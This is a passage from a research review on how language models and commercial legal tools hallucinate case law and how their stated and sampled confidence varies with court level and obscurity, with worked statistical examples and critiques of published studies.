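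These rates are far below those from the recall tests by Dahl and colleagues, in which 84% of GPT-4's Supreme Court citations were false. Both the models and the tasks differ. A model drafting a document can cite the cases it recalls best, so a low error rate in drafting is weak evidence that it can recall obscure ones.

### When a better model has more errors

Letting models choose which cases to cite also complicates comparisons between them. Liu and colleagues counted how often other documents had cited the cases in each model's drafts. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 citations per case. GPT-4o cited a wider range, with a median as low as 105. If models recall prominent cases better, a model that cites less prominent ones may make more errors overall, even if it is more accurate at every level of prominence.

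Suppose that two models each produce 1,000 citations, with these invented results:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark cases cited | 950 | 500 |
| Error rate on landmarks | 2% | 1% |
| Obscure cases cited | 50 | 500 |
| Error rate on obscure cases | 40% | 20% |
| False citations | 19 + 20 = 39 | 5 + 100 = 105 |
| Overall error rate | 3.9% | 10.5% |

The newer model has half the older model's error rate on both landmark and obscure cases, but its overall error rate is nearly three times as high because the two models were tested on different mixes of cases. In a fair comparison, with half landmark and half obscure cases for each model, the older model's error rate would be 21% and the newer model's 10.5%.

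In the real results, this selection effect makes the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o more impressive, because GPT-4o made far fewer errors while citing less prominent cases. The figures also give a rough upper limit on GPT-4o's error rate for the less prominent half of the cases it cited, assuming that the release with the 1.23% error rate also had the median of 105. Out of 10,000 citations, 123 would be false, and about 4,940 would refer to real cases in that half. Even if every false citation was a failed attempt at a case of that kind, the error rate on such cases would be 123 / (4,940 + 123), or 2.4%.

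The selection effect explains the later rise less easily. The GPT-4o models seem to have had the lowest median citation counts, so GPT-5.1 cited better-known cases and should have made fewer errors. But an invented case has no citation count, so the medians can cover only real cases. If GPT-5.1 tried to cite obscure cases more often and failed, its median would not include those attempts. The published figures can't rule this out.

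The study also can't show how models do on the most obscure law. A case with 105 citations is probably much better known than most trial-court rulings, and the study gives one error rate per model rather than one for each court level.

### How a search system answers a question

Search changes the task because the model no longer has to remember the law. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which works roughly as follows:

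1. **Query.** The system turns the user's question into search terms, or into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. **Search.** It compares the query with the documents in its collection.
3. **Ranking.** It orders the matches and keeps the few that seem most relevant.
4. **Reading.** It gives those passages to the model together with the question.
5. **Answer.** The model writes a reply, usually with citations to the passages.

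Search should help most with obscure law. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model may have seen little or nothing about a minor case in training, but a system with a legal database can look up the year of that case just as it would look up the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*.

Even with search, obscurity can cause errors if the collection being searched is incomplete. To build a test of citation checking, Liu and colleagues gathered briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals between 2012 and 2021. The briefs contained 27,949 distinct citations, and CourtListener lacked 2,854 (about 10%) of them. Most of the missing citations used Westlaw or Lexis numbers, which lawyers use mainly for decisions outside the printed series. One was *Walters v. Benedict College*, a 2006 ruling by the federal district court in South Carolina. A GPT-5 agent (a model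 that can carry out a series of searches and other steps) confirmed that the ruling existed by finding another court document that quoted it. The agent might have found nothing if nobody had quoted the ruling.

Some systems wrongly treat a missing case as a fake one. The test included 132 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, and one running on GPT-5 flagged 25%. Claude Code, a commercial agent, flagged only 14 of them (about 11%) when running on Claude Opus 4.8. Such checkers create a new kind of error for litigants who rely on unpublished trial-court rulings, because they can call a real ruling fictitious.

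These figures come from federal appeals, where the law is relatively well documented. Coverage is probably worse for state trial courts, since many of their rulings are not in any public collection.

Ranking can also favour jurisdictions with more documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that most systems rank passages by how closely their text resembles the query, although which rule applies also depends on place and date. Suppose 1,000 passages match a question about rental deposits equally well, and only five come from the user's state. If the system keeps ten at random, it has about a 5% chance of including any from that state. A filter by jurisdiction would solve this, but the system has to know which state the user means, and its documents need accurate jurisdiction labels.

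A model can make mistakes even when it has retrieved the right passage. Magesh and colleagues suggest, as a risk rather than a finding, that a model may have seen so much text about a general rule that it follows that rule instead of a special exception in the retrieved document. If they are right, a system could find the law of a small jurisdiction and still apply the majority rule.

Small weaknesses at each stage multiply. If the system answers only from what it retrieves, then

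chance of a right answer = chance that the source is in the collection × chance that the system finds it × chance that the model reads it correctly

Suppose these chances are 100%, 95% and 90% for a landmark case, and 70%, 80% and 90% for a trial-court ruling. The system will be right about 86% of the time on landmark cases and 50% of the time on trial-court rulings. If the same model without search would have been right 60% and 5% of the time, search raises accuracy on trial-court rulings by 45 points and narrows the gap from 55 points to about 35.

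### The first test of commercial legal tools

Companies that sell legal research tools had made strong claims about retrieval. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested such claims in spring 2024. They registered their 202 questions in advance, so they could not choose them after seeing which ones the tools got wrong.

The study tested Lexis+ AI, two tools from Thomson Reuters (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and GPT-4 without search. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Legal experts graded the answers by hand. Another grader independently graded 48 of the answers, and the grades matched 85% of the time.

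Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) puts GPT-4's rate in the same comparison at 43%.

Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so the ten-point gap between the two is the study's closest thing to a direct measure of what search adds. The measure is rough because, with 202 questions, ten points is only about twice the standard error. The researchers also told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have raised its hallucination rate. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, so each Westlaw answer had more room for an error.

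Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate was low partly because it gave fewer complete answers. Its answers were incomplete, meaning it refused or didn't cite properly, for 62% of the questions, compared with 25% for Westlaw and 18% for Lexis+ AI. Among complete answers alone, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI and about 45% for both Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI.

Seventy of the questions depended on jurisdiction or date, covering disagreements between the circuits, overruled cases and recent changes in the law. One was whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Hallucination rates were slightly higher on these questions than on the 80 questions of general legal research, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about six to eight points. More importantly, the tools also made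 many errors on general questions, such as those from bar exams.

The study shows more about how place, rank and date cause errors. The researchers compared each false answer with the documents that the tool had retrieved, and assigned one or more likely causes:

| Share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
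| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

An authority is inapplicable if it comes from the wrong jurisdiction or court, concerns the wrong statute, or is no longer good law. Multiplying these shares by the overall hallucination rates shows that each tool made this kind of error on roughly 6% to 8% of all questions.

The examples include mistakes that a citation check would miss. Lexis+ AI described a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it as support. Westlaw's tool wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. It also attributed a ruling by a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit to the full court, which had overruled the panel.

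In another case, Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit. But the article it cited reported that the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal ban on gun possession by people under these orders. The answer was wrong when the tool was tested in April 2024, but it would have been much closer to the law by July, because the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit's decision in June.

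Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, a safeguard against citing bad law removed the citation that would have helped a lawyer notice the error.

### Tests since 2024

The companies have changed these tools since 2024, so the rates describe early versions. A Princeton thesis, *Fact or Fiction?*, reports that Westlaw's tool has improved but still hallucinates repeatedly.

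Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, tested newer general-purpose models with and without web search. They took most of their law questions from Magesh and colleagues and added some based on past California bar exams. For each model they used 100 law questions, each with two follow-ups, and checked up to five claims per answer. A claim counted as a hallucination if its cited source did not exist or did not support it, so a true statement with the wrong source also failed. These are the shares of failed claims in three subjects:

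| | Law | Research papers | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking), no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking), with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% |

Search helped least in law. It reduced Claude's hallucination rate by about 12 points but made no clear difference to GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2's rate rose two points with search, but this means little because its rate without search varied between 26% and 34% depending on how much reasoning the researchers asked for.

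These results may understate how much search can help with obscure law. Many of the law questions test rules that every bar candidate learns, and the models had the fewest failed claims on law without search. Search helped much more on research papers and medical guidelines, where the models did far worse from memory. It might also help more with little-known local law, if the open web has the answer. But the test can't settle this because Fan and colleagues left out the circuit-split questions from the original set.

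Another limitation is that an AI judge checked the claims by searching the web. It agreed with human graders 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, but that comparison covered only research papers. The judge may have had trouble checking cases available only in commercial databases.

A separate experiment by Fan and colleagues, using 350 short questions, suggests that newer models still guess about obscure facts. The models often gave false answers about real but little-known artworks and research papers, but were more likely to abstain when the researchers had invented the item. The researchers suggest that a real but obscure item appears in the training text just enough to prompt a guess, but not enough for the model to get it right. If the same is true of case law, a model that reliably rejects invented cases could still misstate real trial-court rulings.

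The evidence on state law is thin. The main result is still the best research tool's high score in the 50-state test of unemployment law. This is encouraging because models might be expected to know such local law poorly. However, the test covers only one subject, and the tools searched statutes, which are easier to collect in full than trial-court rulings.

### Does search remove the problem or move it?

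Search is most likely to remove the pattern for the basic facts that Dahl and colleagues asked about. An opinion normally states its court, date and author, so a system that finds it can report them as easily for a district-court ruling as for a landmark case. A system with search can also check whether a citation is real. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the GPT-5 agent caught every invented citation and every mismatch between a case's name and its citation. When Fan and colleagues tested models on research papers, search cut the share of claims with false references from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Claude.

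The remaining errors might also be easier to fix than gaps in a model's knowledge. Developers can add missing opinions, filter results by jurisdiction and flag overruled cases without training the model on more text about obscure law.

The opposing argument is that search replaces invented sources with misused ones, which are harder to spot. In Fan and colleagues' tests on research papers, many claims cited real sources that didn't support them. With search on, 52% of GPT-5.2's claims and 30% of Claude's failed for lack of support. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, often when it had retrieved relevant documents. In Zhang and colleagues' study of overruled cases, even the best models missed more than a quarter of the overrulings when they had the full text of the decision.

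Automatic checking catches some of these errors, but it also flags correct passages. The GPT-5 agent found 83% of the false descriptions of what a case had decided, but about six in ten of its flags across all types of error were wrong. Only about a quarter of Claude Code's flags were wrong, but it found just 66% of the false descriptions.

There is a convincing case that search reduces invented citations, as long as the system looks up each citation in a sufficiently complete database. The evidence suggests that many misstatements remain even with search, but it is less clear that they are more common in obscure law. A model might misread a Supreme Court opinion as often as a trial-court ruling, in which case search would remove the pattern but leave errors. Gaps in the collection and poor ranking of search results, however, would cause more errors in obscure law. To find out which matters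 more, researchers could ask the same questions with and without search at each court level, and record whether each error came from a missing source, poor ranking or a misreading.

Whether the pattern persists may also depend on who is searching. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can retrieve many rulings that a tenant with a free chatbot cannot. Free public databases can narrow this gap. CanLII, a non-profit service, covers courts across Canada, and Liu and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that expected people to check AI-generated citations with "a simple search on CanLII". But they also report that CanLII did not allow automated agents, so a person had to do the checking.

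## Whether confidence falls as the law becomes more obscure

Errors about obscure law would do less harm if models became less confident as they became less accurate, because users could treat low confidence as a warning. But the common claim is that a model sounds as sure about a little-known trial-court ruling as about *Marbury v. Madison*.

Whether confidence falls as the law becomes more obscure depends on which kind of confidence researchers measure. The 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues measured how consistently a model repeats an answer, and by that measure confidence mostly fell for lower courts, although people often cite the study as evidence that confidence stays flat. No known study has tested whether the confidence a model states in words or numbers changes with court level, case age or jurisdiction.

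### Five measures of confidence

Suppose that someone asks who wrote the opinion in *Harlan v. Tri-County Grain*, an invented 1976 ruling of the federal district court in Nebraska. The model answers "Judge Whitcomb", which is wrong. A researcher could measure its confidence in five ways:

| Measure | What the researcher does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Asks the model how sure it is, from 0 to 100 | 95 |
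| Assertive wording | Looks for phrases such as "certainly" or "I think" | "It was certainly Judge Whitcomb" |
| Sampling agreement | Asks the question ten more times and counts matching answers | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Token probability | Averages the probabilities the model gave to each piece of its answer | 70% |
| Willingness to answer | Checks whether the model ever abstains | It always answers |

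All five results could come from the same model on the same day. As a model writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, or token. Here it gave "Judge" a probability of 100% and "Whitcomb" 40%, for an average of 70%. When the researcher repeated the question, the model named Whitcomb about 40% of the time and other judges the rest of the time.

*Popular but Wrong* (2025), a study of how models' overconfidence relates to the popularity of a subject, uses this kind of average:

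confidence = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₜ) / *t*

Here *t* is the number of tokens in the answer, and each *P* is the probability of one token given those before it. The average can be misleading for case citations, because much of a citation is predictable. Suppose a model gives the volume number a probability of 20%, "F." and "Supp." 100% each, and the page number 10%. The average is 57.5%, but the chance that the model would produce the whole citation again is 0.2 × 1 × 1 × 0.1, or 2%.

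A model's stated confidence is also generated text, so it may not match the probabilities behind the answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites Miao and Ungar's finding that models encode a signal related to calibration separately from a signal for stated confidence. If so, a model could have usable information about its accuracy and still report 95% every time.

Unless they ask for a confidence score, ordinary users see only whether the model answers and how it words the answer. Few would ask the same question ten times to check whether the answers agree. A model's answers could therefore become much less consistent on obscure law without any sign of doubt in the one answer a user reads.

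### What the 2024 study measured

Dahl and colleagues could not see the token probabilities of three of their four models, so they estimated confidence from how often each model repeated its answer. They took one answer at a temperature of zero, then drew ten more at a higher temperature. They used the share of those ten that matched the first answer as the model's confidence, then compared confidence with accuracy to calculate the expected calibration error (ECE).

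| | PaLM 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all checkable tasks pooled | 0.057 | 0.099 | 0.190 | 0.421 |

GPT-4 made the fewest errors of the four models but was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. The researchers conclude that when GPT-4 does hallucinate, it is more likely to mislead users. This holds for users who ask the same question repeatedly and trust the most frequent answer. For users who ask once, it depends on whether GPT-4 also words its wrong answers more assertively, which the study did not test.

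The study measured confidence by how much a model's sampled answers agreed, but later summaries often describe the results as if they concerned how confident a model sounds. LLRX, for example, reports that the study found no correlation between a model's "expressed confidence" and its accuracy. The study also did not find that sampling agreement was unrelated to accuracy. PaLM 2's confidence and accuracy were only about six points apart on average, although its accuracy ranged from near zero on some tasks to near 100% on others.

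The study's detailed results only partly support the statement in its text that calibration was worse on tasks about lower courts. Stanford HAI makes a similar claim, describing overconfidence as "particularly evident" in those tasks.

### Calibration error by court level

Four tasks have calibration results for all three court levels. These are GPT-4's, with examples in the prompt:

| ECE | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
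|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the opinion | 0.454 | 0.357 | 0.320 |
| Citation | 0.191 | 0.138 | 0.099 |
| Existence | 0.149 | 0.073 | 0.024 |
| Naming the court | 0.000 | 0.345 | 0.145 |

GPT-4's calibration error fell at each step down the court hierarchy on three of the four tasks. The exception was naming the court, because the citation identifies Supreme Court cases and the model could hardly be wrong or unsure about them. GPT-4 was still better calibrated on district courts than on appeals courts in that task.

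The results for the other models were similar. Across four tasks and four models, district courts had a lower ECE than appeals courts in 14 of 16 comparisons, and a lower ECE than the Supreme Court in ten. The Supreme Court had the lower ECE in the other six, four of which were on the task of naming the court.

One of those comparisons may rest on a reporting error. The published error rates and ECEs for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on naming district courts are identical to three decimal places, both with and without examples in the prompt. Two such different models are unlikely to match that closely by chance, so one set of results may be a copy of the other.

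A lower ECE doesn't mean that a model knew more about district courts, since a very inaccurate model can still be well calibrated.

### How far confidence can have fallen

The study does not report average confidence for each court level, but accuracy and ECE together put limits on it. The difference between average confidence and accuracy is a weighted average of the gaps in all the groups. Gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out in that average, whereas the ECE adds up their sizes. The difference therefore cannot be larger than the ECE:

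accuracy − ECE ≤ average confidence ≤ accuracy + ECE

If the model is overconfident in every group, nothing cancels and average confidence equals the upper limit. For GPT-4 on naming the court, the limits are:

| | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 50.9% | 16.9% |
| ECE | 0.000 | 0.345 | 0.145 |
| Highest possible average confidence | 100% | 85.4% | 31.4% |

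GPT-4's confidence fell from 100% for the Supreme Court to at most about 31% for district courts, so by this measure the claim that its confidence stayed flat is false for this task. But most of the fall probably reflects the number of possible answers, which is one for the Supreme Court and 94 for district courts.

The drop in GPT-4's confidence from 85% to 31% between the lower two levels is more informative, if the model was overconfident throughout, as the researchers report. Its confidence fell by 54 points and its accuracy by 34, so its confidence moved closer to its accuracy.

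The author task allows the same calculation for all four models. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by the highest possible average confidence:

| Author of the opinion | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20%, 65% | 4%, 39% | 8%, 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15%, 50% | 2%, 16% | 5%, 14% |
| PaLM 2 | 14%, 28% | 1%, 13% | 2%, 6% |
| Llama 2 | 12%, 57% | 1%, 66% | 1%, 49% |

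These are upper limits, so they don't prove that confidence fell. But if the models were overconfident in nearly every group, the limits are close to the true averages, and confidence did fall for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Llama 2 fits the common claim much better, because its confidence seems to have risen on appeals cases while its accuracy dropped to almost zero.

Whether confidence fell enough depends on how one compares it with accuracy. The gap between GPT-4's confidence and accuracy on this task narrowed from 45 points for the Supreme Court to 36 for the appeals courts and 32 for the district courts. But the ratio of confidence to accuracy got worse, rising from about three on Supreme Court authors to ten on appellate authors and five on district authors. A lawyer who trusted any answer that GPT-4 gave at least half the time would still have been misled often at every court level.

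### Three cautions about the arithmetic

Dahl and colleagues corrected the published ECE figures by subtracting an estimate of the small gaps between confidence and accuracy that chance alone creates. The true upper limits could therefore be slightly higher than the ones above, though the difference should be small with 5,000 cases per level. The heading of the calibration table gives 100 cases, but the standard errors of about half a point fit the larger number.

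Abstentions are a bigger problem, and they make it impossible to calculate GPT-4's average confidence on the citation task. GPT-4 declined to give a citation for 73% of district-court cases. Its average confidence on district-court cases was at most 10% if the calibration analysis counted those refusals as wrong answers, and at least 63% if it counted them as non-hallucinations, as the study did when computing error rates. The first reading seems to fit the study's formula better, but the formula doesn't mention abstentions. On the author task, GPT-4 abstained less than 1% of the time, so how abstentions were counted makes little difference.

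The third caution is that the study's report of overconfidence in all cases can't be right for the existence task. Without examples in the prompt, PaLM 2 correctly accepted 98.4% of real district-court cases and had an ECE of 0.183. Because only 1.6% of its answers were wrong, overconfidence can explain at most 1.6 points of that error. The rest must be underconfidence, which puts PaLM 2's average confidence at about 83% or lower. Its main answer was nearly always "yes", which was correct, but it often changed to "no" when asked again.

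### Why wrong names repeat and wrong citations don't

Sampling agreement depends on the kind of answer as well as the model's knowledge. PaLM 2's citation results are easy to interpret because it never abstained. Its average confidence was at most 23% for Supreme Court citations, 1% for appeals courts and 0.2% for district courts. When asked for a district-court citation ten more times, it almost never repeated its main answer.

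This is nearly perfect calibration, but it requires little self-knowledge. A model guessing a volume and page number has thousands of plausible choices, so its guesses rarely match each other. When asked for a judge, it tends to return to the same few famous names, which Dahl and colleagues give as the reason for the high calibration error on courts and authors.

Repeated sampling would therefore be a good test for invented citations but a poor one for wrong names or for errors on yes-or-no questions. With examples in the prompt, Llama 2 answered that none of the real cases existed, and its repeated answers agreed almost completely. Its ECE on that task was above 0.99 at all three court levels.

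This also complicates comparisons between court levels. If models can name fewer famous judges in one court than in another, their wrong guesses will agree less there, and they will look better calibrated without being any better at detecting their own errors.

### Agreement and error in three cities

*Place Matters* found that accuracy on local law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney was strongly linked to sampling agreement, which is the number of times out of ten that a model gave its most common response.

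They measured the link with Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 when one quantity always falls as the other rises, and 0 when the two are unrelated:

| | All errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three models | −0.891 | −0.939 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.929 | −0.929 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.881 | −0.833 |
| GPT-4o | −0.596 | −0.624 |

When a question was asked several times, the answers that came back more often were less likely to be wrong. The researchers suggest that developers could treat low agreement among answers as a warning sign, since legal questions are important enough to justify asking each one several times.

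The correlations make the warning look more reliable than it would be in practice. They appear to be calculated from at most ten points, one for each level of agreement, rather than from 900 separate responses. That would explain why GPT-4o's correlation of −0.596 misses the usual 5% significance threshold, which it would easily pass if it were based on 300 responses. A correlation of this kind shows that average error falls steadily from group to group as agreement rises, but not how many wrong answers remain in the group with full agreement, which a user would need to know.

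How the researchers counted agreement may also have affected the result. Two responses matched only if they were identical word for word, so a model that gave the same law in slightly different words was counted as inconsistent. Replies that no written law applied, which the study counted as non-errors, may also be shorter and easier to repeat exactly. Gemini gave most of these replies and had the strongest correlation.

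The study does not report agreement separately for each city, so it doesn't show whether the models were less consistent on Sydney's law, where they made the most errors. The overall correlation makes this likely, but the models could have repeated their wrong answers more often about Sydney than about Los Angeles.

### Do models decline more often on obscure law?

Willingness to answer is easier for users to see, and Dahl and colleagues provide direct evidence on it. Without examples in the prompt, the two OpenAI models abstained at these rates:

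| Abstentions | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation, GPT-4 | 9.5% | 25.3% | 38.6% |
| Citation, GPT-3.5 | 4.1% | 19.5% | 29.5% |
| Quotation, GPT-4 | 68.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Quotation, GPT-3.5 | 77.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Author, GPT-4 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Author, GPT-3.5 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.4% |

Both models declined to supply citations and quotations much more often for lower courts. But GPT-4 did not decline more often when asked who wrote a lower-court opinion, although more than 90% of its answers to that question were wrong. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 never declined to give a citation or an author at any court level.

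How often a model abstained depended on the prompt as well as on its knowledge of the law. Adding three worked examples to the prompt cut GPT-3.5's abstentions on district-court citations from 29.5% to 5.4%, but raised GPT-4's from 38.6% to 72.9%.

Newer models rarely decline when a prompt asks them to list authorities. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, without search. They turned 1,000 American court opinions from the past decade into realistic questions from a lawyer and asked the models which cases to cite. The correct answers were the cases cited in the original opinion. One question concerned a New Jersey passenger whom police had charged after searching a car without a warrant.

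The score, known as F1, rewards a model for including the right citations and penalises it for adding others:

F1 = 2 × matching citations / (citations given + citations in the court's opinion)

No model scored above 7 out of 100, whether starting from nothing or completing a partial list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, scoring 6.8 from nothing and 6.35 with a partial list. SaulLM-54B, which was trained specially on legal text, scored about 4 on both tasks.

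Chen and colleagues then examined the models' failed responses, which they defined as those scoring 40 or less. They included a third task, in which a model had to identify a case from an anonymous description of its facts. The misleading answer rate, their term for the share of failed responses that named a specific citation or case, was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for GPT-5-mini.

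### How misleading were the misleading answers?

That rate includes some answers that would not mislead anyone, since a model might name a real and relevant case that the court did not cite. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and had reviewers sort a sample of unmatched citations into invented, garbled, irrelevant and possibly relevant ones, but they don't report how many fell into each group.

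A short answer can also fail even if every citation in it is right. The court in the New Jersey case cited at least 13 authorities. A model that named only three of them would score 2 × 3 / (3 + 13), or 37.5 out of 100, which the benchmark would class as misleading. Such answers must be uncommon, since average scores are below 7, but the rate still measures failure to match a list rather than the number of false citations.

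The instructions also encouraged the models to answer. The researchers told them to act as legal research experts and to list the relevant authorities directly. To see how much this mattered, they ran three smaller open models again with an added instruction not to guess, and to say so when they could not verify a citation:

| Misleading answer rate | Original prompt | With the added instruction |
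|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 98.3% |

The instruction made Llama and Qwen abstain more, but it didn't help any of the models find correct citations, and scores stayed near zero. A different AI judge graded this experiment, so its rates are comparable only with each other.

The models gave almost no correct answers, so the experiment can't test whether they abstained on the right questions. A model that declined a random third of the questions would have produced much the same result as one that declined those it was likely to get wrong.

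Another part of the benchmark asked models to check a citation rather than supply one. Models scored much higher on this part, so Chen and colleagues conclude that checking is easier. But most of the scores for spotting altered volume or page numbers may mean very little. Under their rules, a model that claimed to find an error in every paragraph but never gave the right correction would score 40, and 16 of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48.

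Chen and colleagues do not break down their results by court, state or date, so the benchmark doesn't show whether models abstain more on obscure law. But if at least 94% of a model's failures contained a specific answer, the model declined to answer in at most 6% of them. It therefore can't have declined much more often on obscure cases, unless such cases were rare in the test.

### Stated confidence in legal tests

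Two studies from 2026 asked models for a number on legal questions. Both found high confidence in wrong answers.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) comes closest to testing stated confidence on different kinds of law. The researchers asked several commercial systems to judge legal cases and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Accuracy declined on modern cases about statutes, but average confidence remained between 8.8 for Perplexity AI and 9.4 for ChatGPT running GPT-5.2.

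This supports the common claim, but for a different contrast. A modern statutory case is not necessarily obscure, and the models may have found these cases harder to reason about rather than to remember. The study's main measure is the share of all cases in which a system was wrong and rated its confidence at 9 or above. That share rises whenever accuracy falls, even if confidence is unchanged. For a system that always reports 9, the share would be 10% on questions it gets wrong 10% of the time and 40% on questions it gets wrong 40% of the time. The researchers therefore describe their results as evidence of confident errors, not as an estimate of calibration.

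*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) ran a pilot with 1,000 randomly chosen questions in which GPT-6 Luna had to choose the correct legal holding from a list and state its confidence. Some lists contained no correct holding, so the model should have abstained. On those lists, it still picked a holding 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two specialised decision models on the same questions.

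The stated confidence levels were still useful. When the researchers treated any answer below 90% confidence as an abstention, GPT-6 Luna made far fewer wrong picks and did about as well as when a decision model could veto its answers. They add that finding the right threshold requires questions with known answers. A threshold that works for appeals-court holdings might fail for trial-court rulings, and no known study has tested this.

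*Commit or Abstain?* also gives a reason to be careful with all such results. Models don't state a confidence level in normal use, so the main study asked only for answers. Even a well-calibrated confidence level doesn't help a lawyer who never asks for it.

### Assertive wording

The claim that models *sound* equally sure is about their wording, which no known study has measured in answers about obscure law. The nearest evidence comes from answers to general-knowledge questions.

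*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) looked for strong and weak expressions of certainty in answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong expressions than when it used weak ones. Llama 3.1 was about equally accurate with either.

When GPT-4o worded an answer strongly, it was wrong 15% of the time (11% in English and 18% in Mandarin). The rate was 39% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 49% for the 8-billion version. These rates depend on accuracy as well as wording, since a model that worded every answer strongly would have a rate equal to its overall error rate. The higher rates for the Llama models therefore show that users can rely less on their strong wording, but not that they word their answers more strongly than GPT-4o.

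The results might not carry over to law. Legal writing has its own conventions for expressing doubt, such as "courts have generally held", and a model may use these phrases because they appear in its training text. Such a phrase means that the law is unsettled, rather than that the model is unsure whether the case exists.

### Rare facts outside law

Studies of general knowledge give some reason to expect stated confidence to stay high on obscure law. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts, describes a proposed rule that error rises steadily as a subject becomes less popular, while confidence does not fall in proportion. This is very close to the common claim about law, but the survey is summarising another team's work on general facts, and confidence could still fall somewhat under the rule.

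*Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) gives an example of how this could happen. The researchers asked a model who received the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize. The correct answer was Michio Sugeno. The model named Geoffrey Hinton, a much more famous computer scientist, and gave its confidence as 93%. The error resembles the legal models' tendency to name well-known justices as authors, but one example can't show how common such errors are.

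The evidence on small models is more systematic. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* found that models with three to nine billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Such a model's stated confidence would almost have to be flat across all three court levels. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence did. This suggests that the agreement among a model's sampled answers could fall on obscure cases while its stated confidence barely moved.

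The same paper cites an older, contrary finding that, for some models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability, although still too high. The best measure seems to depend on the model and on how researchers ask.

A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models to rate an answer that came either from the model itself or from the user. Models were more confident in their own answers, and this confidence differed little between right and wrong ones. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user had supplied the answer but up to 60% when the model had, so the models could apparently recognise these errors, but not in their own answers. A lawyer might therefore get a less overconfident assessment by pasting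 a citation into a new conversation and asking whether it is right, though nobody seems to have tested this on case law.

Stronger models are not reliably better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, July 2026) compared 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer adds 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.09 at 30%. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, as with GPT-4 in the legal study. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guessed at random and reported its true chance of being right.

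### The missing comparison

A search found no study that compares models' stated confidence, or the assertiveness of their wording, across court levels, case ages or jurisdictions. People usually claim that models sound equally sure about famous and obscure law. This is plausible, given the high stated confidence in wrong answers elsewhere, but it remains untested in that form.

The test would not be hard to run. Researchers could take the cases that Dahl and colleagues released and ask a current model to choose the author of each opinion from the same number of names at every court level, so that the Supreme Court's short list of justices gives no advantage. They could record all five measures for each answer. If accuracy fell from 80% on the Supreme Court to 40% on district courts while stated confidence stayed at 95%, the common claim would be right about stated confidence, even if sampling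 agreement dropped to 45%. A developer could then warn users by showing sampling agreement instead of stated confidence.

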